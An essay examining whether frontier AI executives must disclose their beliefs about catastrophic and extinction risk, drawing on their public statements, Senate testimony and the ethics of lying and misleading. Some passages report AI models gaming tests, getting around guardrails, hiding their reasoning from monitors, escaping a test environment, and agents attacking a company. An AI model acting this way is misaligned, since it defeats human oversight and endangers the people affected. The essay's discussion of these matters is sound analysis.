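# Ethical and legal duties of AI executives to disclose their beliefs about catastrophic risk

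## What AI executives believe, what they say, and what disclosure means

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that AI could kill enormous numbers of people, or everyone, and have kept building it. Does an executive who believes this have to disclose it, and if so, to whom and how fully?

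An executive could be morally obliged to give the public an honest account of a danger even if no court could require it. Most of the relevant law is American because most of the companies are. It forbids deception and sometimes requires companies to disclose facts, but it very rarely requires anyone to state a belief about the future. So whether an executive has a duty to disclose depends a lot on what kind of disclosure people are asking for.

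Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction. A credence is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. For example, someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of extinction has a credence of 10% in it.

### The public record

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." His public remarks became milder over the years, as shown by a collection of them that the journalist Garrison Lovely published in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age," did not mention extinction and specified one downside, disruption to labor markets.

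Critics and defenders both cite a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%.

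Some leaders have given numbers. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language summary of reporting by Axios, gives Amodei's estimate of the probability that AI would destroy humanity as 10 to 25% and that of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as 20%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the probability fairly high without giving a figure. But when Amodei gave his range in a 2023 podcast interview, he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which includes outcomes short of extinction.

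Other executives rate the risk low. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical." By April 2024 he was more careful, and said only that nothing Meta or its rivals would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. If Zuckerberg and Huang mean what they say, they have no alarming beliefs to disclose, and any duty they owe must concern something else. According to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, argued in November 2026 that people ignore other choices when they treat superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as inevitable and building it safely as the only problem. His argument doesn't show how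 likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

AI executives' warnings grew louder again in 2026. In January Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology," a 20,000-word essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *On The Adolescence of Technology*) welcomed Amodei's willingness to state his views but did not find the essay entirely frank. He took its message to be that AI might kill everyone, and that one mustn't say so too plainly.

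By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and Musk replied "Dario is right," according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. That month Altman also said AI could go very badly if people lose control of the future to it or if power concentrates in one person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

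On November 30, 2026, two more essays proposing common rules appeared within hours of each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote, without giving any probabilities, that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, might be beyond human control, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

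Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* two weeks after the company he heads went public with a prospectus that names existential risk. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small." Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

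Amodei's optimism is conditional on the right choices being made, so it doesn't reveal his overall credence, which also depends on how likely he thinks those choices are. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if the industry builds carefully and 40% if it doesn't, and considers the two equally likely. The overall credence is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. This person could sincerely tell one audience that the risk is very small with the right choices and another that it's about one in five.

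### Four things a person could disclose

An executive might withhold not only a credence but also risk evidence, meaning the test results, incidents and internal assessments on which a credence may rest. Altman disclosed some of this evidence in August 2026, when he told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger threshold in the company's safety rules. Neither disclosure reveals how likely Altman thinks a catastrophe is.

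An executive can also state a belief without disclosing the evidence for it. If the public hears only that an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, it can't tell whether that figure comes from test results or temperament. Evidence is easier to check than a belief because it is usually recorded in dated documents that more than one person has seen. It is also useful to people who think the executive's judgment is poor.

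Disclosure can also cover a company's internal plans. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2," which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and said it had no current plans to release the model externally (covered in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An outsider who judged the state of the technology by products on sale would have missed that model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei, in his November essay, also disclosed a plan to delay a new model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks.

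The last is disagreement inside the company. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman told the New York Times on November 18 that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a terrible idea but differed on the risks and the safeguards. Twelve days later the two men signed an essay written as "we" throughout. A joint text like that is normal for a company and isn't dishonest, but readers who missed the interview had little reason to suspect that the signatories disagreed about the danger. The size of such a disagreement is useful to know when nobody can measure the risk directly.

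### Lying, misleading and withholding

To lie is to assert what one believes to be false. To mislead is to create a false impression through statements that may each be true. To withhold is to leave unsaid what one believes or knows, without creating a false impression. Suppose a house buyer asks about damp and the seller replies that he repainted the cellar last spring. If he did repaint it, but to cover the damp, he has misled the buyer without lying. If he instead says that he won't discuss the cellar and that the buyer should hire a surveyor, he has withheld what he knows.

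Lying and misleading are hard to tell apart from outside when the belief is a probability. An executive who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% but claims to think it is 1% is lying. If the same executive says "I don't think we're all going to go extinct," that's true, since he considers survival four times as likely, but many listeners would conclude that he sees little to worry about. Altman's remark of November 2023 has this form, and whether it misled anyone depends on the probability he assigned to extinction, which he didn't state.

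When an interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about AI and extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question, and viewers could see that he hadn't. Silence is more troublesome when the audience can't tell that anything is missing, or when the speaker doesn't correct someone's mistaken account of their views.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

That last situation arose on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern. Altman answered about jobs, saying that he expected a significant impact, that it was hard to predict,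 and that he was hopeful about the work people would do afterwards. He didn't correct Blumenthal's reading of the sentence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying alongside Altman, pointed out a little later that Altman had never named his worst fear, and doubted that it was employment. Blumenthal let Altman reply, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong." He added that OpenAI wanted to be vocal about that, but he did not mention extinction.

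It is hard to call Altman's answer a lie, since nothing suggests that he disbelieved what he said about jobs. People who think he was merely withholding can point out that the senator himself raised jobs and that a witness may choose which part of a question to answer. The 2015 sentence was also public, and Blumenthal had just read it aloud, so Altman was hardly concealing it.

The argument that Altman's answer was misleading starts from listeners' assumption that an answer addresses the question, which the philosopher Paul Grice made central to his account of meaning. Blumenthal had offered an interpretation of Altman's own words and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Answering about employment without correcting the interpretation suggests that it was right. The interpretation was strained, because unemployment doesn't threaten humanity's continued existence.

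Altman's first answer was misleading if a speaker who leaves someone else's mistake uncorrected has helped to create the false impression. That seems the better reading, because Altman was the one person in the room who could say with authority what he had meant. His second answer partly corrected that impression. "Significant harm to the world" is consistent with a fear of extinction but also with many milder fears, so after it the exchange looks closer to withholding.

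Altman might have changed his mind since 2015, but then the natural reply was to say so. His other statements from the month of the hearing make a complete change of mind unlikely. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a proposal that he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published that month for governing systems with "power beyond any technology yet created." Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the extinction statement. Both statements are also evidence against a settled plan to hide his view.

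### What insiders have said

Employees might be the first to notice if executives were hiding their beliefs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing of Anthropic's Claude models, said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Both statements are in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters report.

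Lawmakers of both parties reacted with alarm, but Hubinger's figure is compatible with the range Amodei had given years before. These two warnings don't show a gap between staff and leadership, at least on the number. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Coxon was criticizing the industry's dynamic and "wasn't calling out to us." That reading is generous to Anthropic, since Hindustan Times reported that Coxon named both Anthropic and OpenAI as companies in the race.

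A report from November is better evidence of a gap. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for her Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) reproduces her opening claim that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes their reasons. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to game the tests and get around its guardrails. Models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, and some give explanations designed to satisfy the humans who monitor them.

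Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also reports this concern. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

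The leaders have acknowledged part of this themselves. Altman spoke of misalignment in August, and OpenAI's essay of November 30, published six days after Mills's report, treats the difficulty of monitoring stronger models as the first problem to solve. The internal disagreement came out through reporters, who revealed how many colleagues doubted that release could ever be safe and that some wanted training to end.

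A second Axios report, published the day after the first, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. It also mentioned an old product slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Amodei disputed the report in a reply quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, calling it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will to AI. The report and the denial could both be accurate, because a chief executive may not share a view that is common among the company's staff.

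The same caution applies to all the staff testimony. Coxon and Hubinger can report their own credences but only infer those of their employers. Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small, self-selected part of two large companies. However, an employee at one of the leading companies, who had talked privately with most of the people concerned, told Lovely that the founders' worry was usually genuine. Lovely attributed the softer tone of 2023 and 2024 to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allowed that views might have changed. Nobody can observe private beliefs, and the public remarks are consistent with either explanation.

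Executives' conduct is somewhat better evidence of their beliefs because it requires them to give something up. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and Anthropic accepted its six-week delay. But an executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% might do the same as one who puts it at 30%, and so might one who mainly feared new legislation after the midterm elections. Amodei has also made a promise that depends on his private view. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that if Anthropic's leaders "ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Although outsiders can see whether Anthropic stops, they have no way to check whether its leaders still believe this.

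## The moral case for a duty to disclose

Outsiders depend on AI executives to say what they believe about catastrophic risk, and there are two arguments that executives should do so. One is based on the danger that AI companies create for other people, and the other on ordinary honesty. These arguments support different duties.

### The argument from imposed risk

The argument has four premises:

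1. Building frontier AI imposes a risk of death on people who haven't consented to it.
2. People who face such a risk have a claim to know about it when they could act on the knowledge.
3. AI executives know relevant things that other people don't.
4. Telling people costs little compared with what is at stake.

If all four are true, executives must tell people about the risk.

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, and finds three differences, each of which he thinks gives Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody has a reliable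 estimate of the probability in Altman's case, vastly more is at stake, and the driver asked his passengers, while Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people he might endanger.

Häggström concludes that the companies shouldn't build such systems until they can show that the risk is small. Disclosure wouldn't satisfy him. A driver who announces a risky jump and makes it over his passengers' objections still wrongs them. But making the jump without warning them would be worse, because they would lose their chance to protest or get out. The duty to disclose is therefore a lesser duty, and it binds people who go ahead whether or not they should.

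Building AI could endanger people without imposing a risk in the sense that matters morally. Nearly everything people do endangers somebody slightly, and if every such risk violated a right, nobody could drive. The philosopher David McCarthy nevertheless defended a right against imposed risk in a 1997 article. Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk*, treats it as a right that other considerations can outweigh, and gives a central place to fair exchanges of risk. Drivers endanger one another about equally and all get to use the roads. A farmer in Bolivia gets no comparable exchange from a frontier AI developer in San Francisco, since he imposes no similar risk on anyone there and has no influence over what the company does.

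He might benefit, though. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls this number his Faust parameter. Häggström doesn't give his own, but he puts the current risk in double digits and thinks that far too high. He also points out that limiting the risk of each release wouldn't limit the total risk. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

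An executive might reply that someone else would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Häggström lists this belief among the causes of the AI race, and says that together with commercial incentives it leads companies to act like players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the belief is true of one company, and its presence in the race makes everyone slightly safer, that could justify building the technology, though it wouldn't justify silence about its risks. A passer-by who notices that a bridge is about to fall should warn the people on it even though he did nothing to weaken it.

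### What use is a warning to someone who can't opt out?

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing risk on people wrongs them, even when no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. He builds on Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous person needs a variety of options to choose from, and compares imposing risk to laying traps where someone might walk. A reviewer for Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, wasn't persuaded that risk reduces autonomy in this way, especially when the victim never learns of it and never comes to harm. Still, the comparison shows why a warning is valuable, since someone who knows where the traps are can walk around them.

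The comparison with medical consent is awkward because nobody could avoid an AI that kills everyone. A patient who hears about the risks of an operation can refuse it, but no large engineering project would go ahead if every person on Earth could refuse it. Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, writes that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out," and thinks it shouldn't be called informed consent.

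Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Warnings serve this purpose because voters can't approve or reject a risk they have never heard of. But one vote changes very little, so the case for warning people is strongest for those whose decisions change a lot, such as legislators, regulators and heads of government. There is also a weaker reason to tell everyone else, by analogy with patients who have untreatable illnesses. They usually want to know their prognosis because it affects how they spend the time they have.

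### What an executive's belief adds

In Häggström's example, the passenger can see the bridge and work out the odds without the driver's help. The public can't do this with unreleased AI models. Executives see test results and incident reports from these models, so it is easy to defend the premise that they have more evidence about the risks than other people do.

A duty to disclose is harder to defend when an executive's probability estimate rests on evidence that is already public. The estimate could still be useful if it draws on years of experience with the systems. It also tells people something about the executive. If a driver wants to jump a gap in a bridge despite putting the chance of a fatal crash at 1%, a passenger who learns this finds out mainly how much risk the driver will accept, rather than how safe the bridge is. Voters deciding whether companies should make these choices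 alone have a similar interest in knowing what odds executives will accept.

Executives are most likely to dispute the premise about the burden of disclosure, since speaking could hurt their companies and perhaps safety itself. But the potential harm is very large. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't rest his case on that figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to well-known paradoxes. An executive who puts the chance at 10% can't use those paradoxes as an excuse, since 10% isn't tiny.

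### The dam engineer

Suppose an engineer who helps run a dam thinks it has a 10% chance of collapsing this winter. A collapse would kill all 5,000 people who live in the valley below, so by her estimate the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500.

At first, only she has seen the pressure readings, which she took herself. She clearly has to tell the authorities, who could lower the water, and the residents, who could leave. She should give both groups the readings, so that others can check her estimate, and the estimate itself, because most residents won't know what the readings mean without it.

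Now suppose the engineer's readings are on a public website. If independent engineers have studied them and published their own estimates, hers is one more opinion and she has less reason to offer it. If nobody qualified has looked, the residents need her judgment almost as much as before. Her job also gives her a reason to speak, because the residents know that she sees the readings every day and will assume from her silence that she isn't worried. Her silence may therefore mislead them, while a stranger's would only withhold an opinion.

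Finally, suppose nine colleagues have studied the same readings and each puts the chance of collapse at 0.1%. Their disagreement is evidence that she has made a mistake, so she should recheck her work and probably lower her estimate. But a resident who averaged the ten original estimates would get (10% + 9 × 0.1%) ÷ 10 = 1.09%, or about 55 expected deaths, compared with 5 at the colleagues' estimate. Averaging is a crude way to combine opinions, but it shows that a lone dissenter can matter.

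The disagreement does change what she should say and to whom. If she set off the sirens, residents would assume the alarm reflected the considered view of the dam's staff. She should instead tell the safety authority what she thinks, that all her colleagues disagree, and why she isn't convinced. The authority should also ask how independently her nine colleagues reached their view. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, describes in *On Lies and Liars* how organizations build up ready answers to newcomers' worries. Honest members then repeat these answers, believing they have thought the matter through themselves. If all nine learned the same reassuring answers from the dam's owner, their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

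AI executives have unpublished test results, but much of the other evidence is public, and some qualified people think the risk is higher than the executives do, while others think it is lower. So an executive who announces how likely they think a catastrophe is should also say how far colleagues agree.

### Sincere alarm with poor grounds

The engineer's colleagues may be right, and she may be alarmed because she misread a gauge. According to *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, which criticizes Oberdiek's account, he measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. By that measure, the dam may be quite safe, leaving the engineer no serious danger to report. But she can't tell, because a mistaken alarm feels the same as a justified one.

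She can take reasonable care before she speaks by checking the gauge and consulting other people, and she can share her evidence along with her estimate so that someone else can catch any mistake. But she shouldn't wait for proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the case of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was sound than to take off and have it fail. The entry argues more generally that plausible signs of danger can justify precautions even when they fall short of what scientists would accept as established.

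If the dam survives the winter, that won't mean she should have kept quiet. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a heavy load crosses it, although the chance of collapse is 50%. If the bridge happens to hold, a theory that judges actions by their actual outcomes implies that he acted rightly. Such a theory doesn't help anyone who must decide before the load arrives.

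The comparison with AI is weakest on where the numbers come from. A dam engineer can consult the records of many other dams, but nobody has any record of how superintelligent systems behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts failure rates drawn from long experience of a component with experts' estimates for a new type of component, which are much less certain. An executive who says "20%" is reporting a personal judgment, and listeners who mistake it for a measurement will be misled. The executive therefore has to explain the grounds for the number and how uncertain it is, which most who have given numbers in interviews have not done.

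### The argument from honesty

The duty of honesty applies to anyone who talks about AI risk, whether or not they help create it. It forbids deceiving others but, on the usual view, doesn't require people to disclose what they believe.

Sissela Bok, in her 1978 book *Lying*, defines a lie as an intentionally deceptive statement and argues that liars always need a justification, while truth-tellers usually don't. She tests a justification by asking whether the liar could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those lied to. If an executive lied about how likely he thought a catastrophe was in order to prevent panic, he would have to persuade the public that it was right to deceive them about a danger to their own lives.

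Few executives need to say anything so plainly false, and many people think misleading someone with a true statement is more respectable than lying. Chappell's *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints* tells the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is in general no better than lying. In one of her examples, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks about peanuts, he truthfully says that he didn't put any in. This is no better than telling her that the meal is safe. If Saul is right, the truth of Athanasius's answer doesn't excuse him. His excuse is that his pursuers meant to harm him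 and had no claim to an honest answer, which AI executives can't say of the public.

Some definitions of dishonesty cover more than Saul's examples. In work described by the business school Chicago Booth, Huppert and Levine define it as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, and they include some dodging of questions.

### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In October 2023, Connor Leahy, then the head of Conjecture, and Alfour applied a similarly broad standard to AI in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They counted it as lying to hide a belief when this will predictably lead others to believe something false. The essay claimed that too many people in AI safety privately thought all progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) should stop, but publicly backed milder measures that seemed more feasible. Leahy and Alfour also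 claimed that many leaders of AGI companies privately favored a stop and kept quiet because saying so would hurt them in the race. They didn't name these leaders or give evidence that a reader could check.

The moral case for disclosure is partly that someone who conceals an alarming belief makes it harder for others who hold it to speak, and that leaders do the most damage because their subordinates copy them. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* adds a practical objection to toning down one's views for strategic reasons. To do it well, people would have to predict how it will affect a complicated public debate, and they have little reason to think they can.

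Many readers objected to the word "lying." One who replied to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the behavior was misleading at most, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader said he seldom mentioned the iron supplement he took every week. People who met him would wrongly assume he took none, but he didn't think that amounted to lying to them.

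Alfour replied in *On Lies and Liars* by defining lying as communicating "anti-information," which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He allowed exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is or protecting one's private life, but wanted much stricter standards where human extinction is at stake. He still counted omissions as lies, but his definition handles the iron supplement case fairly well, because a man who never mentions his supplements doesn't make his acquaintances any more wrong. By the same reasoning, an executive who never discusses AI risk usually isn't lying about it. But one who often lists his worries about AI and always leaves out the largest is misleading listeners, who will reasonably assume the list includes whatever worries him most.

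Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people working on AI policy, drew the line between lying and withholding differently in a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. He described advisers who talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons, though an AI takeover worried them more. He didn't consider this lying, because they did believe in the bioweapons danger and people in politics leave out much of what they think. But he would call it a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they believed there was.

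It can be hard to tell whether people have disclosed their beliefs even when they are asked directly. Another commenter cited Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND. When Senator Gary Peters asked him how great a risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon, Matheny began with "I don't know" and then turned to policies that would help in any case. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Others said that the question was partly about timing, on which he could well have been unsure, and that it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. None of them could prove the point without knowing what Matheny believed. Altman's answers to the Senate in 2023 are hard to judge for the same reason, though one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that even a 10% credence is high enough that an executive should report it in full when elected officials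 ask.

Leahy and Alfour had singled out the researcher Paul Christiano for his silence. A colleague of his objected that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without strong evidence, because doing so makes further discussion almost impossible. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. Under a definition as broad as Leahy and Alfour's, it's easy to mistake someone who disagrees for someone who secretly agrees. Another writer agreed that people should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic, but denied that they should therefore call for a pause, since he thought a general pause would be bad policy. An executive who puts the risk at 20% and opposes a pause may be mistaken, but isn't being inconsistent or dishonest.

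The critics are right that "lying" is the wrong word for staying silent about one's beliefs. A policy adviser posting as OliviaJ argued similarly in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreeing that unstated beliefs make honesty harder for others but finding the talk of lying and cowardice misplaced. Leahy and Alfour have a stronger case against people who give different audiences conflicting accounts of their views, since at least one audience is misled about what they think.

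A duty to be honest would still allow an executive to say, "I have an estimate of the chance of extinction and I'm not going to share it." If the argument from imposed risk is sound, an executive who is building the system also has a duty to share the estimate.

### Executives who think the risk is negligible

Executives who see no serious danger have no alarming belief to disclose. If they give a view, honesty requires them to give their real one, so they must not feign alarm. Some critics already suspect that AI companies issue warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. An executive who warned of extinction for that reason would be deceiving the public just as much as one who concealed a fear.

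The argument from imposed risk implies a more demanding duty for executives. On Oberdiek's view, the size of a risk depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence, so an executive can impose a serious risk while sincerely believing that there is none. If he has test results that would worry other people, his confidence is a poor reason to withhold them, since others would bear most of the harm if he were wrong. Häggström would put the burden on him to show, before releasing a system, that the risk is small.

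Sincere belief isn't a complete defense. In an 1877 essay, the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who had doubts about an old ship, talked himself out of them, and let it sail. The ship sank and the passengers drowned. Clifford held him responsible for their deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had, and said he would have been just as guilty if it had come home safely. A duty that applied only to executives who were already worried would reward those who, like the shipowner, avoided looking for evidence. The duty to share risk evidence therefore has to cover executives who aren't worried, and it also has to require them to run the tests that might change their minds.

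## Reasons for staying silent, and the replies

An executive who accepts a duty to disclose may still have good reasons to keep quiet about some things. These reasons justify different amounts of silence. For example, fear of helping terrorists is a reason not to publish a method, but it doesn't justify hiding a belief that catastrophe is likely, let alone telling people they are safe.

### Reasons to withhold details

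If an AI model can help someone make a pathogen, a company that explained which steps it helped with would also help others make one. Describing the software flaws that an AI agent used to escape from a test environment would likewise help others exploit them. Even a general warning can do harm. In a 1999 memo that a journalist recovered from a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

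The memo is a good argument against drawing attention to dangers that attackers have overlooked, but the potential for misusing AI is already widely known. Anthropic's prospectus listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Nobody could build a weapon from that list. When details could help attackers, computer-security researchers often delay publishing them. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An AI executive could likewise tell a government agency first and the public later. An executive's estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't explain how to cause one, so security is no reason to withhold it.

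Confidentiality is another reason to withhold details. Executives learn much of what they know about the risks from staff who speak in confidence. If engineers expected their doubts to be published, they might stop writing them down, and executives would then know less. Executives also owe loyalty to colleagues and shareholders, who would suffer if trade secrets got out.

A duty of confidence has limits when lives are at stake. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to protect their clients' information but puts public safety first. An engineer whose employer overrules a warning about danger to life must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. Few AI executives belong to such a profession, but it's hard to see why they should owe the public less. A chief executive can also usually decide what the company publishes, so he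 can't claim its secrecy is forced on him. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they didn't promise never to criticize the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the requirement. A more junior executive has a better excuse for not speaking publicly, but could still go to the board and then to a regulator.

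The last worry about disclosing details is that they might spur rivals on, as alarm about a technology has done before. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American bomb program. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that someone other than Google should build it first, and they founded OpenAI that December.

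Companies already advertise what their models can do, which tells rivals more than executives' fears would. A company that announces its models' abilities but not their dangers encourages competitors without giving them a reason for caution. Concern about helping rivals therefore justifies keeping secret how a company achieved a result, but not whether the result frightened its leaders.

### Reasons to withhold a credence

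Two honest executives could read the same test results, and one might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% while the other puts it at 40%. Since readers may mistake these personal judgments for measurements, an executive might reasonably conclude that giving no number would mislead the fewest people.

A rough estimate can still be useful, depending on the decision it informs. Suppose a legislator would vote for outside audits of AI companies if the chance of catastrophe were above 1%. An executive who can say only that it's between 5% and 40% has told her enough, because the whole range is above her threshold. Seismologists have records of past earthquakes, but they face a similar problem because the chance of a large earthquake on any given day is usually below 1%, even during a run of small tremors. In 2011, an international commission advising the Italian government on earthquake forecasting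 still recommended that the public have access to these short-term probabilities.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust in a speaker only slightly. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on how readers react to uncertainty about figures such as unemployment. Trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. Those figures came from established statistical methods, so the finding may not apply to a guess about human extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that the public can only handle confident answers. Having only a rough estimate excuses an executive from naming a single figure, but not from saying that the risk is substantial if they believe it is. It is equally a reason to avoid confident reassurance.

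Some critics think that warnings themselves mislead because they are a form of marketing. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He writes that cigarette companies answered unwelcome evidence by asking for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention to speculative future dangers. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement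 and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

An honest executive would have a reason to stay quiet if they believed that listeners would take a warning about catastrophic risk as an advertisement for a powerful product, or would stop paying attention to people AI is already harming.

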